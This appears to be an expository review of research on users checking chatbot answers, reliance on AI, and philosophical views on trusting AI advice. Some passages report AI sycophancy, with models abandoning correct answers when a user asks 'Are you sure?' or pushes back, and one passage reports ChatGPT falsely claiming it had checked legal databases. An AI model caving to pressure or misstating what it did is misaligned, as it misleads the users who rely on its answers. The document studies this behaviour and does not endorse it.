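Conversation records show how often users openly question what a chatbot has written. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or had agreed to let researchers collect. Most of the systems were well known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and the newest conversations date from October 2025.

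A language model sorted the users' messages. About three-quarters of the pairs of answers and user replies (368,644) qualified for the main analysis, because the answer contained a recommendation or a claim that could be true or false, and the reply engaged with it. In 28.7% of these pairs, the user showed scrutiny, which means visibly asking for support for the answer ("What is your source?") or disputing it ("The notice says Monday"). In the other 71.3%, users carried on without visibly doing either.

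The answers gave users little to check. Biswas and Lin searched for phrases that appeal to research, reports, experts or other authorities, and found them in 31.9% of qualifying answers. Only 1.33% of qualifying answers contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the matched phrases weren't appeals to authority. Correcting for that lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

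The gap between these percentages may be smaller on a user's screen than in the data, because ChatGPT and Gemini often show sources as buttons or panels, which the collected records don't preserve reliably. This makes 1.33% a poor estimate of how often users can open a source. More importantly, appeals to authority and web addresses were almost unrelated, so users can't take a phrase such as "according to official guidance" as a sign that a link will follow.

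Among conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth with the most scrutiny, in which users questioned about 71% of answers or more. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. A likely reason is that users test technical instructions quickly and can report when a command fails, while a mediocre paragraph gives them no such clear sign of a problem.

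The wording of an answer only weakly predicted what the user would do next. Users asked for support slightly more often after answers that expressed uncertainty. The topic and the stage of the conversation predicted users' replies better than the features of the answer did, but still not well.

Such data don't show checks that users make outside the chat and don't mention. A driver who looks up the torque in the handbook, finds that it matches and asks about the next step counts as accepting the answer without scrutiny. Someone who takes the list out to the car and never writes again doesn't appear in the data, because Biswas and Lin could use an answer only if the user replied to it. When instructions work smoothly, most users may well never reply.

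So the 28.7% figure doesn't measure the share of answers that users check, or how often they catch real mistakes, since a user can also dispute a correct answer. The language model's sorting seems decent but hasn't been fully tested. One person reviewed 200 examples of each label and agreed with the label on 89% of the requests for support and 92% of the disputes, but that review couldn't measure how many cases the model had missed.

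### Asking the same AI again

Users can easily ask "Are you sure?", which Biswas and Lin count as scrutiny. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested the question's effect in *Certainty robustness* by giving four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, asking "Are you sure?" after each answer, and marking both replies.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right afterwards |
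|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 132 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 67 |

GPT-5.2 did far worse after the question than before it. Gemini 3 Pro corrected only 7 of its 31 wrong answers, so a user who took its second reply as confirmation would have kept the other 24 mistakes. The other models corrected an even smaller share of theirs.

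The effect also depends on how the user words the objection. When Saadat and Nemzer wrote "You are wrong!" instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's right answers fell from 131 to 49, while GPT-5.2's fell only to 114. A user who doesn't know how a model tends to respond to objections can't tell whether a changed answer fixes a mistake or just goes along with the user.

Newer models still differ in this way. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, six of them on arithmetic problems with known answers. When users objected politely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Under four of the six polite wordings, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, usually accepted the objection without showing any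 working. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

This suggests asking the chatbot to work the answer out again and reading the working, instead of asking whether it is sure. The working doesn't prove that the answer is right, however. When Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with a mistake in it, the model sometimes defended the wrong answer more firmly than when it had only the answer. The method suits quantities a model can calculate, such as the amount of paint for a room. A model can't derive the torque of a wheel nut or the deadline for a ballot, so it needs to look these up in a source.

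Users can also ask the same question again in a new chat, where the model can't see its first answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this with 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, collected in sets of 50 per question. On the science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the error rate for a recipe should be much lower. But a model that has learned an outdated deadline will probably repeat it in every new chat.

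Going back to the same chatbot makes more sense when the user has something new to report. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback. That feedback could be "The screw won't turn," a photograph of the part, or the text of the manual. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information to help it find the mistake.

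### Asking a second AI

A second chatbot helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 out of 100 false claims. If their errors were independent, ρ would be zero and they would share only four mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues measured a typical correlation of 0.25 between models' written answers, and at that level they would share eight. The second model would then catch 12 of the first one's 20 mistakes instead of 16.

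Agreement between two models is some evidence that a claim is true, but less than it seems. In tests with 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That figure is a worst case, the tests included many false claims, and some of the models were small, so it isn't an error rate for today's chatbots.

Pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues measured this by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

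*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more often when both are wrong. So although better models make fewer mistakes, checking one against another may catch a smaller share of them.

Asking many models doesn't reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. The 87% figure is probably too high for procedures, because models writing their own steps can differ in more ways than models choosing from a short list.

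Disagreement between chatbots is more useful for noticing errors than agreement. If one chatbot gives a deadline of Sunday and another gives Tuesday, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look up the deadline.

A second AI also has particular trouble noticing missing steps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed 240 answer keys. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries researchers had added, but only 10% to 15% of the correct entries researchers had removed. The gap changed in size with stronger reviewers and more information, but the reviewers still caught a larger share of the wrong entries than of the missing ones.

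Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that check doctors' notes against a transcript of the consultation. They compared the scores a model gave to a flawed note and to a clean version of the same note. The flawed note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time if it had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time if a fact was missing (chance would give 50%). Rewording the question and taking votes among repeated answers didn't make the models useful for finding omissions.

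Fox and colleagues caught more omissions by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones, while the best ordinary scoring method caught 8.3% at a similar rate of false alarms. This is a clear improvement, but the method still misses most omissions.

A user could ask a second chatbot for its own list of steps, without showing it the first list, and compare the two line by line. These studies did not test this method, and it won't reveal a step that both chatbots leave out. A manual or an official page is a better source for the second list. When GPT-5 graded How2Bench answers against a reference procedure, it reported a critical failure in 83.7% of the procedures that people had judged faulty. It also reported one in 17.6% of those that people had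 judged valid, so a user who gets a warning from such a check still has to consult the manual or official page.

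## What leads people to accept or question an AI's instructions?

Users can miss even obvious mistakes if they don't look for them. How hard they look depends partly on how much they already trust the chatbot and partly on the form of its answer.

In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults how much they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots (*Large Language Models in the UK*, 2026). On elections, health, legal matters and public services, between 63% and 71% trusted it at least "somewhat", and between 16% and 24% trusted it "very much". On these topics, people trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media.

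Regular use predicted trust much better than age, gender, education or politics. Among people who used a chatbot at least weekly, the odds of trusting its information were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high as among everyone else, depending on the topic. For example, if half of the others trusted it, four times the odds would mean that 80% of weekly users did.

The survey can't show whether trust or use comes first. People who trust chatbots may use them more, and good experiences may also build trust. But a mistake lowers trust only if the user notices it.

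Trust in the general population is probably somewhat lower than these figures. The participants came from an online panel for paid research, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. Regular users trust chatbots more, so a sample with too many of them will overstate trust.

Trust in the chatbot is only one influence on whether people rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance in which people also weigh how likely they are to be right on their own and what is at stake.

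Knowing the subject seems to make people somewhat less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online workers made decisions about tutoring, sometimes with wrong suggestions from an AI. In most conditions, the online workers followed wrong suggestions more often than the tutors did, though the difference was not significant when the only explanation was a written account of the AI's reasoning. The groups also didn't differ significantly when they had no AI suggestions, so the tutors' advantage doesn't seem to come simply from being better at the task.

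### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation might help a reader spot a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw one reply from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. They recorded how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

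| Theta's reply | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Right final answers if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 72% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 69% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When a reply had both, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it had neither, so the explanation cancelled most of the protection that the links gave. (People followed bare answers more often when they were wrong, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

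Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a right answer with no explanation or links, 71% said they would probably ask one. That fell to 28% with an explanation, and to 13% with both an explanation and links.

The last column of the table is a calculation, not a result of the experiment:

right final answers = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

In this formula, r is how often the AI is right, a is how often people follow it when it is right, and b is how often they follow it when it is wrong. The calculation assumes that people would respond to an AI that is right 90% of the time as they did to Theta, which was right half the time. By this calculation, explanations do more good than harm whenever the AI is right more than about 30% of the time, because they raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by less than five points.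 But the formula gives every mistake the same weight, and if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, links without an explanation would be the best choice.

Even the best figure, 74%, is well below the 90% that people would get by accepting everything. Most of the loss comes from people rejecting right answers. Researchers have studied underreliance less than overreliance, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that underreliance can be just as harmful, and cites a study in which it persisted even though the models explained their answers.

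Links could have protected people more, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time when they opened a link, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may arise because careful people click more. Theta's links were also better than many real ones, since the researchers had checked that the pages existed and were relevant to the question. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations could raise trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

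Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only half. People accepted the contradictory replies 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations of wrong answers. This comparison is weak because the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, people usually accepted a visible contradiction, even in a reply of no more than 180 words.

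An explanation helps most when the reader can easily check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A driver told to loosen the wheel nuts before jacking up the car can check the reason by picturing the wheel spinning in the air. Reasoning can't confirm Arizona's deadline, so a fluent explanation of the wrong date may only make a voter more confident in it.

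### Length and stated confidence

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but little of this reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right, made after reading the model's explanation. The experiments involved 301 people and three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

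One measure was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

discrimination = pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

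Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The LLM judge in How2Bench also favoured longer text.

People were also much less confident in replies that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate.

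Yet participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so realising an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

An AI's expressed uncertainty should be more useful to someone who can look things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and let them open links or search the web. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, shown to one group as a single score for the whole answer, to another as scores for each argument in a diagram, and to the third as red shading on individual words.

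None of these displays made people significantly more accurate. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those shown no information about uncertainty, and they agreed more often with its wrong answers as well as its right ones. People who saw scores for each argument felt less sure of their own answers but opened fewer links and ran fewer searches. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

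The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects. Models also often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so more accurate scores might have helped more. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, people who saw the AI's confidence level became better at following the AI when it was right and not following it when it was wrong. Small differences in phrasing may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty reduced it less.

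### Warnings and training

Popular chatbots usually carry a general warning that AI can make mistakes. In a randomised experiment with 400 people, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. The tasks were logic questions from a law school admission test and numerical estimates from pictures. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three measures reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. This is probably because people also rejected more of the correct advice. In some conditions, they became more confident after making bad decisions.

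Specific warnings may lower trust more than a general disclaimer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation about health. On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 2.73 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw the disclaimer. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks, while an explanation of how the models work made no clear difference.

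The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people could tell good health advice from bad, so the fall in trust could mean better judgement or just more suspicion. The people who saw the cards had just read about a series of AI failures, and the effect may fade.

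Still, the cards lowered trust selectively. They made chatbots less attractive relative to a web search for medical questions and for tips on living with an impairment, but not significantly so for lifestyle advice or companionship. The cards also had a larger effect on people who knew less about AI. This is promising, because among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew less trusted chatbots more. But Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two quiz questions.

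Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each. The researchers then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the questions. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail.

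The lesson also made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions outside their scope. Similarly, someone who learns that chatbots make mistakes about voting deadlines might reject correct advice about how to seal a ballot envelope.

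The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the study had no control group, everyone saw the same questions twice, and the participants came from the researchers' own network. An earlier study with the same lesson found no improvement in people's final answers. As with stated doubt, knowing when to avoid a model doesn't help someone who has no other way to do the task.

Such lessons also become harder to write as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. When errors are rarer and more scattered, a short list of weak subjects covers fewer of them. Lessons about causes of error, such as recent rule changes, may stay useful for longer.

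### Committing to an answer first

Some systems make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a kind of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before accepting advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. This makes sense, because people who have already given an answer can compare it with the advice and have a reason to look again if the two differ.

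Measures that get people to question an AI's instructions require extra effort, which many people dislike. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often found the most effective measures frustrating or complex.

The new experiment in that paper is the closest controlled test of whether forcing helps people judge a procedure. After seeing each AI-written plan, one group of the 214 participants had to identify the assumptions behind its steps, another had to imagine a key step changing or failing, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than people who imagined changes, but neither group differed significantly from people with no extra questions. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants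 and tasks suggested that looking for assumptions made people's judgements less accurate than having no extra questions.

People rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, even though it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Because the questions came after the plan, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people committed to an answer before seeing the plan.

Committing first would be hard for a beginner anyway, because a person who has never changed a wheel can't write out the steps. Guessing is easier for a question like another of Theta's, whether lungs contain more water than skin. A beginner could make a smaller commitment, such as predicting what a step will do before trying it, but these studies didn't test that.

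### What carries over to instructions

In most of these experiments, people chose an answer on a screen, whereas someone following instructions has a job to do at the same time. None varied the explanations, sources or warnings attached to right and wrong instructions that people then carried out. Any conclusion about instructions is therefore partly a guess.

The effect of length will probably carry over to step-by-step instructions, because people can judge a list by its appearance before they start. It may do more harm there, since a fifteen-step list can look more thorough than a five-step one but is more likely to contain a critical failure. However, Steyvers and colleagues varied the number of words, not steps, and a long list may put some readers off.

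Links will probably protect people less. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened one, even though answering the questions was their only task. *The Decision to Verify* cites another study, in which people who researched products with an LLM-based search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. Someone repairing a car has less attention to spare. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept a model's output without proper checks when a task demands more than they can process, so a user is more likely to check a source before starting work than halfway through.

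Instructions that appear within the work may be even harder to question. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), people followed augmented-reality instructions overlaid on their view of real objects. They highly trusted the instructions and described them as part of the task. The researchers suspect that a simple display with no visible sources encourages people to accept steps uncritically, and that focusing narrowly on the display could make them overlook hazards. They leave this for future studies to test. Their interviews also suggest that people who trusted the guidance worked more fluently and confidently, and they might lose some of that by stopping to question every step.

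People may also follow an AI because the alternatives are worse. In *Lost in Instructions*, blind participants considered product manuals the most authoritative source but turned to AI tools because the manuals depended heavily on pictures. A survey about trust would miss this reason for relying on AI.

A person following instructions often gets feedback from the task, unlike someone who accepts a wrong fact. This feedback can also correct too little trust, because a sceptical user can try a harmless step and see that it works. Stated uncertainty may also be more useful in instructions, since a driver who learns that only the torque figure is doubtful can look up that one number.

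Early success can lead people to trust later steps too much. If the first six steps of a wheel change work, the driver has some reason to trust the seventh. But almost any set of instructions would get parking on level ground and loosening the nuts right, so success with those steps is little evidence that the torque is correct.

Failure can be just as hard to interpret. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. Students followed correct guidance but still answered incorrectly in 66 conversations, and followed it and answered correctly in 65. In another 46, they ignored correct advice and answered incorrectly, which was more common than following incorrect advice. A student who gets a bad result after following good guidance may well blame the guidance. A driver who can't loosen a wheel nut may also blame a correct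 instruction when the problem is that the wrench is too short.

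## Is a good track record enough, or must the adviser also be trustworthy?

A stranded driver could ask a chatbot or phone a mechanic for the steps to change a wheel. Preferring the mechanic may look like prejudice if both give correct steps equally often, but the mechanic would probably feel bad about a mistake and might have to pay for the damage, and neither seems true of a chatbot. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences matter in deciding whose instructions to accept.

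### Reliability as the only test

We can trust a thermometer without asking whether it is sincere. If a chatbot is also an instrument, only its reliability matters. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) sets out the philosopher Ernest Sosa's conditions for believing an instrument. It must be reliable in the situation, and its user needs a good reason to assume so, such as having seen it work many times or having heard from others that it does.

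This view suits instructions well, because the same ten steps work whether they come from a caring mechanic, a bored one or a machine. On this view, care and honesty matter only because careful and honest people tend to give better instructions.

The comparison with instruments is weaker for the kinds of error each makes. Iizuka points out that someone who glances at a clock wants only the approximate time, so a small error does no harm. A chatbot can get nine steps of a procedure right and omit the tenth. The apartment seller who missed the 30-day wait had mostly correct instructions, but the sale was still in trouble.

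Iizuka also shows that an unreliable adviser can be useful to someone who is good at spotting mistakes. In a simple model, a is the share of the AI's statements that are true. The user accepts true statements and ignores false ones with probability b:

share of accepted statements that are true = ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements the user accepts are true.

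Iizuka doesn't claim that users are this good, and people who only read an answer probably aren't. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who had links followed 73.4% of right answers and 68.2% of wrong ones. If we put those rates into the model, and the AI is right 60% of the time, the answers people accept are right 62% of the time. The questions were unusually hard, but that is almost no filtering. Users who can safely try a step and see what happens can filter answers much better, so a mediocre chatbot may be good enough for changing phone settings but not for working on brakes.

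### Betrayal and responsibility

Other philosophers think trust involves more than expecting good performance. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", as Freiman (2024) recounts in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. Artefacts can't betray us. A driver may be angry at a jack that collapses, but the jack hasn't broken a promise. Karen Jones concluded in 1996 that trust is not an attitude we can adopt towards machinery.

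*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this reasoning to AI, in response to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to establish a relationship of trust with AI. The paper considers three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to have emotions, and the normative account requires that others be able to hold it responsible. AI meets neither requirement. It does meet the requirements of the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, not trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches a similar conclusion about medicine, where AI systems can be reliable but, on this view, not trustworthy.

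No track record covers every situation, which is one reason to want a responsible adviser. If a driver mentions that the car is on a slope, a mechanic who would have to answer for an accident has a reason to stop and ask how steep it is. But researchers can also measure how often a chatbot asks such questions. If it asks about the slope as often as a good mechanic would, someone who cares only about reliability can include that in its track record.

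Pepijn Al gives two further objections in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, despite also opposing talk of trust between people and AI. Some people do feel trust in AI, and we trust other things that aren't human, such as animals and institutions. The first objection is weak because a feeling of trust can be misplaced. The example of institutions is better, but a tax office consists of people who can make and break promises, so it is more like the company behind a chatbot than the chatbot itself. Trust in a guide dog is harder to explain away. It suggests a looser kind of trust, close to a willingness to depend on something, that doesn't require responsibility.

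The disagreement is therefore partly about what "trustworthy" means. Whatever the definition, Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy can divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it. A driver who thinks the chatbot is responsible may not ask who tested its instructions, or who would be liable if they were wrong.

### Meeting the norms of a function

Simion and Kelp explain how an AI could be trustworthy without a human mind, much as a heart can work as it should without intentions. According to Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, they hold that an AI is trustworthy for a task if it has an obligation to complete the task and a strong enough disposition to do so. The obligation comes from the AI's function, which can be its design function (what its makers built it to do) or its etiological function (roughly, what explains why it exists or why people keep using it).

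The account gives a single reason why various properties make an AI trustworthy, which Choi sees as a strength. For example, a repair assistant would fail at its job if it left out battery warnings, just as it would if it gave the wrong steps.

But a general chatbot's function is hard to identify. Developers train it to produce responses that graders judge to be good, and a fluent procedure with a missing step may satisfy a grader. If its function is to produce such responses, a chatbot could meet its norms and still mislead people, whereas the same procedure is a failure if its function is to help users reach their goals. The account works better for a tool with one purpose, such as a coach for reviving someone whose heart has stopped. For a general chatbot, the norms might better come from the role it is playing, so that it has to meet a technician's standards when it gives repair advice.

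In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues accept Simion and Kelp's idea and add a requirement from Jones's later work, that a trustworthy adviser also signals what others can and can't depend on it for. Such signals can make two equally accurate chatbots very different to use. Suppose each gives 90 good procedures in 100, but one marks 15 of the 100 as doubtful, including eight of the ten bad ones. A user who checks those 15 against a good manual ends up with 98 good procedures. With the other chatbot, the user would have to check far more procedures to get the same result.

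*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) argues that reliable technology is not enough, because the other agents involved must also be trustworthy. This seems right for chatbots, since the company that runs one can replace the model at any time.

### Do chatbots give testimony?

Much of what people know comes from testimony, which in philosophy means being told something by someone. On some accounts, a listener is entitled to believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. If a chatbot's output counts as testimony, users might be entitled to accept it just as readily.

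According to Freiman, the usual view that machines can't testify assumes that a testifier must intend to tell someone something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be the kind of thing that can be trusted. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony" for similar reasons. Yet she accepts that passengers who discover that the voice is automatic can go on believing it, so they can learn the platform number from something that, on her view, hasn't told them anything.

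Freiman suggests a new category, "AI-testimony", for output that states something that can be true or false, comes from a machine with no other human directly involved, and seems to the listener like human speech. Instructions don't quite fit the first condition. "Loosen the nuts first" is a rule, so it counts as AI-testimony only if the user takes it to mean something like "loosening the nuts first is the right way to do this".

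Iizuka looks instead at what the listener does. A user who takes a chatbot's output at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, while one who interprets the output, as a doctor interprets a reading, treats it as an instrument. The same driver can do both with one list, following the steps in the order written but using the torque figure as a clue about what to look up.

Heersmink and colleagues think the resemblance to testimony is itself a danger, because people judge the result of a statistical computation by the standards they use for speakers. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that inventing categories such as AI-testimony doesn't help much with the important questions. He proposes treating AIs as if they were human testifiers when this helps to answer a question, while remembering the differences. Bell's approach is probably the most useful for someone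 who has been given a list of steps by an AI, because it raises the question of how people normally decide which advisers to believe.

### Which ways of judging a source still work?

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five ways people decide whether to believe what they read, and argues that chatbots undermine most of them. Magnus is writing about claims, but people can also test a procedure by trying it, which changes some of these conclusions.

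People often accept a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus denies that a chatbot can be one, because it models how people talk about the world and has no separate model of the world itself. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

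That example is dated because chatbots can now search the web. Magnus's argument also proves less about instructions than it may seem to. Researchers can test how often a chatbot's instructions for changing a wheel work without settling whether it has a model of a car. A chatbot can also pass on someone else's authority by linking to a page from the manufacturer or the state, provided the user opens the page and finds the step there.

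People also judge advice by its style. A person who can write like a physicist usually knows some physics, but Magnus argues that this connection doesn't hold for chatbots, because their training makes them fluent whether or not the content is right. Style is no more reliable when the reader can try the procedure. Even paid graders of How2Bench procedures missed obvious errors in smooth text.

Readers can still recognize some wrong answers from their content. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it replied that the idea was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing what the thesis is. Magnus therefore thinks that readers can use plausibility to reject a chatbot's answer but not to accept one, since a chatbot can present a guess and a fact in the same way. The same applies to procedures. A reader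 can reject the plan for the wooden toy because it contradicts itself, but can't accept the plan for selling the apartment just because it is plausible, since that plan was also wrong.

Magnus's fourth method is to test a source on familiar topics and, if it does well, believe it about unfamiliar ones. He calls this calibration, though that is not the word's usual meaning. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the tester's own did. But ChatGPT gave a fairly good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then a terrible one of the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers. A home cook who gets good recipes from a chatbot could be similarly misled about canning low-acid vegetables, where a mistake can cause botulism.

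A good track record is better evidence about a saved procedure than about the chatbot that wrote it. If a list of steps for resetting a router worked last month, the same list will probably work on the same router today, but the chatbot may write a different list if the user asks again.

Finally, people can consult several sources and believe only what the sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and the shared errors in package names and voting deadlines support this. He also asks why anyone who will consult traditional sources anyway would bother with the chatbot. That is a fair question about claims, but a chatbot is often still useful for procedures because it can arrange the steps for a particular case, and finding one torque value in a handbook takes less time than working out the whole job from it.

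Magnus allows that there may be other methods. The obvious one is to try the procedure, which doesn't depend on the chatbot's authority, style or honesty. This works when the result is visible, comes soon and is easy to undo, as with a phone setting, but not for a ballot deadline, because a voter given the wrong date would discover the error too late to vote.

### Whose track record is it?

Anyone who relies on a track record has to decide which cases belong to it. The same event belongs to many groups of similar events, and each group can give a different probability, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases. In the voting test, GPT-5.5's overall score in English was much higher than any model's score for Arizona. An Arizona voter should give more weight to the Arizona score, even though it rests on far fewer answers.

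A chatbot's track record in giving instructions is specific to a version of the model, a kind of task and a kind of user, and all of these change. In March 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa and once got 1802 and another time 1815, although Leonardo died in 1519. In July the answer was 1502. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

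How well people do with a model's help can depend as much on the user as on the model. In the study of requests written by language models, people who also had reference information about the task did better with the same requests. A friend's good experience with a chatbot may partly reflect what the friend already knew about cars.

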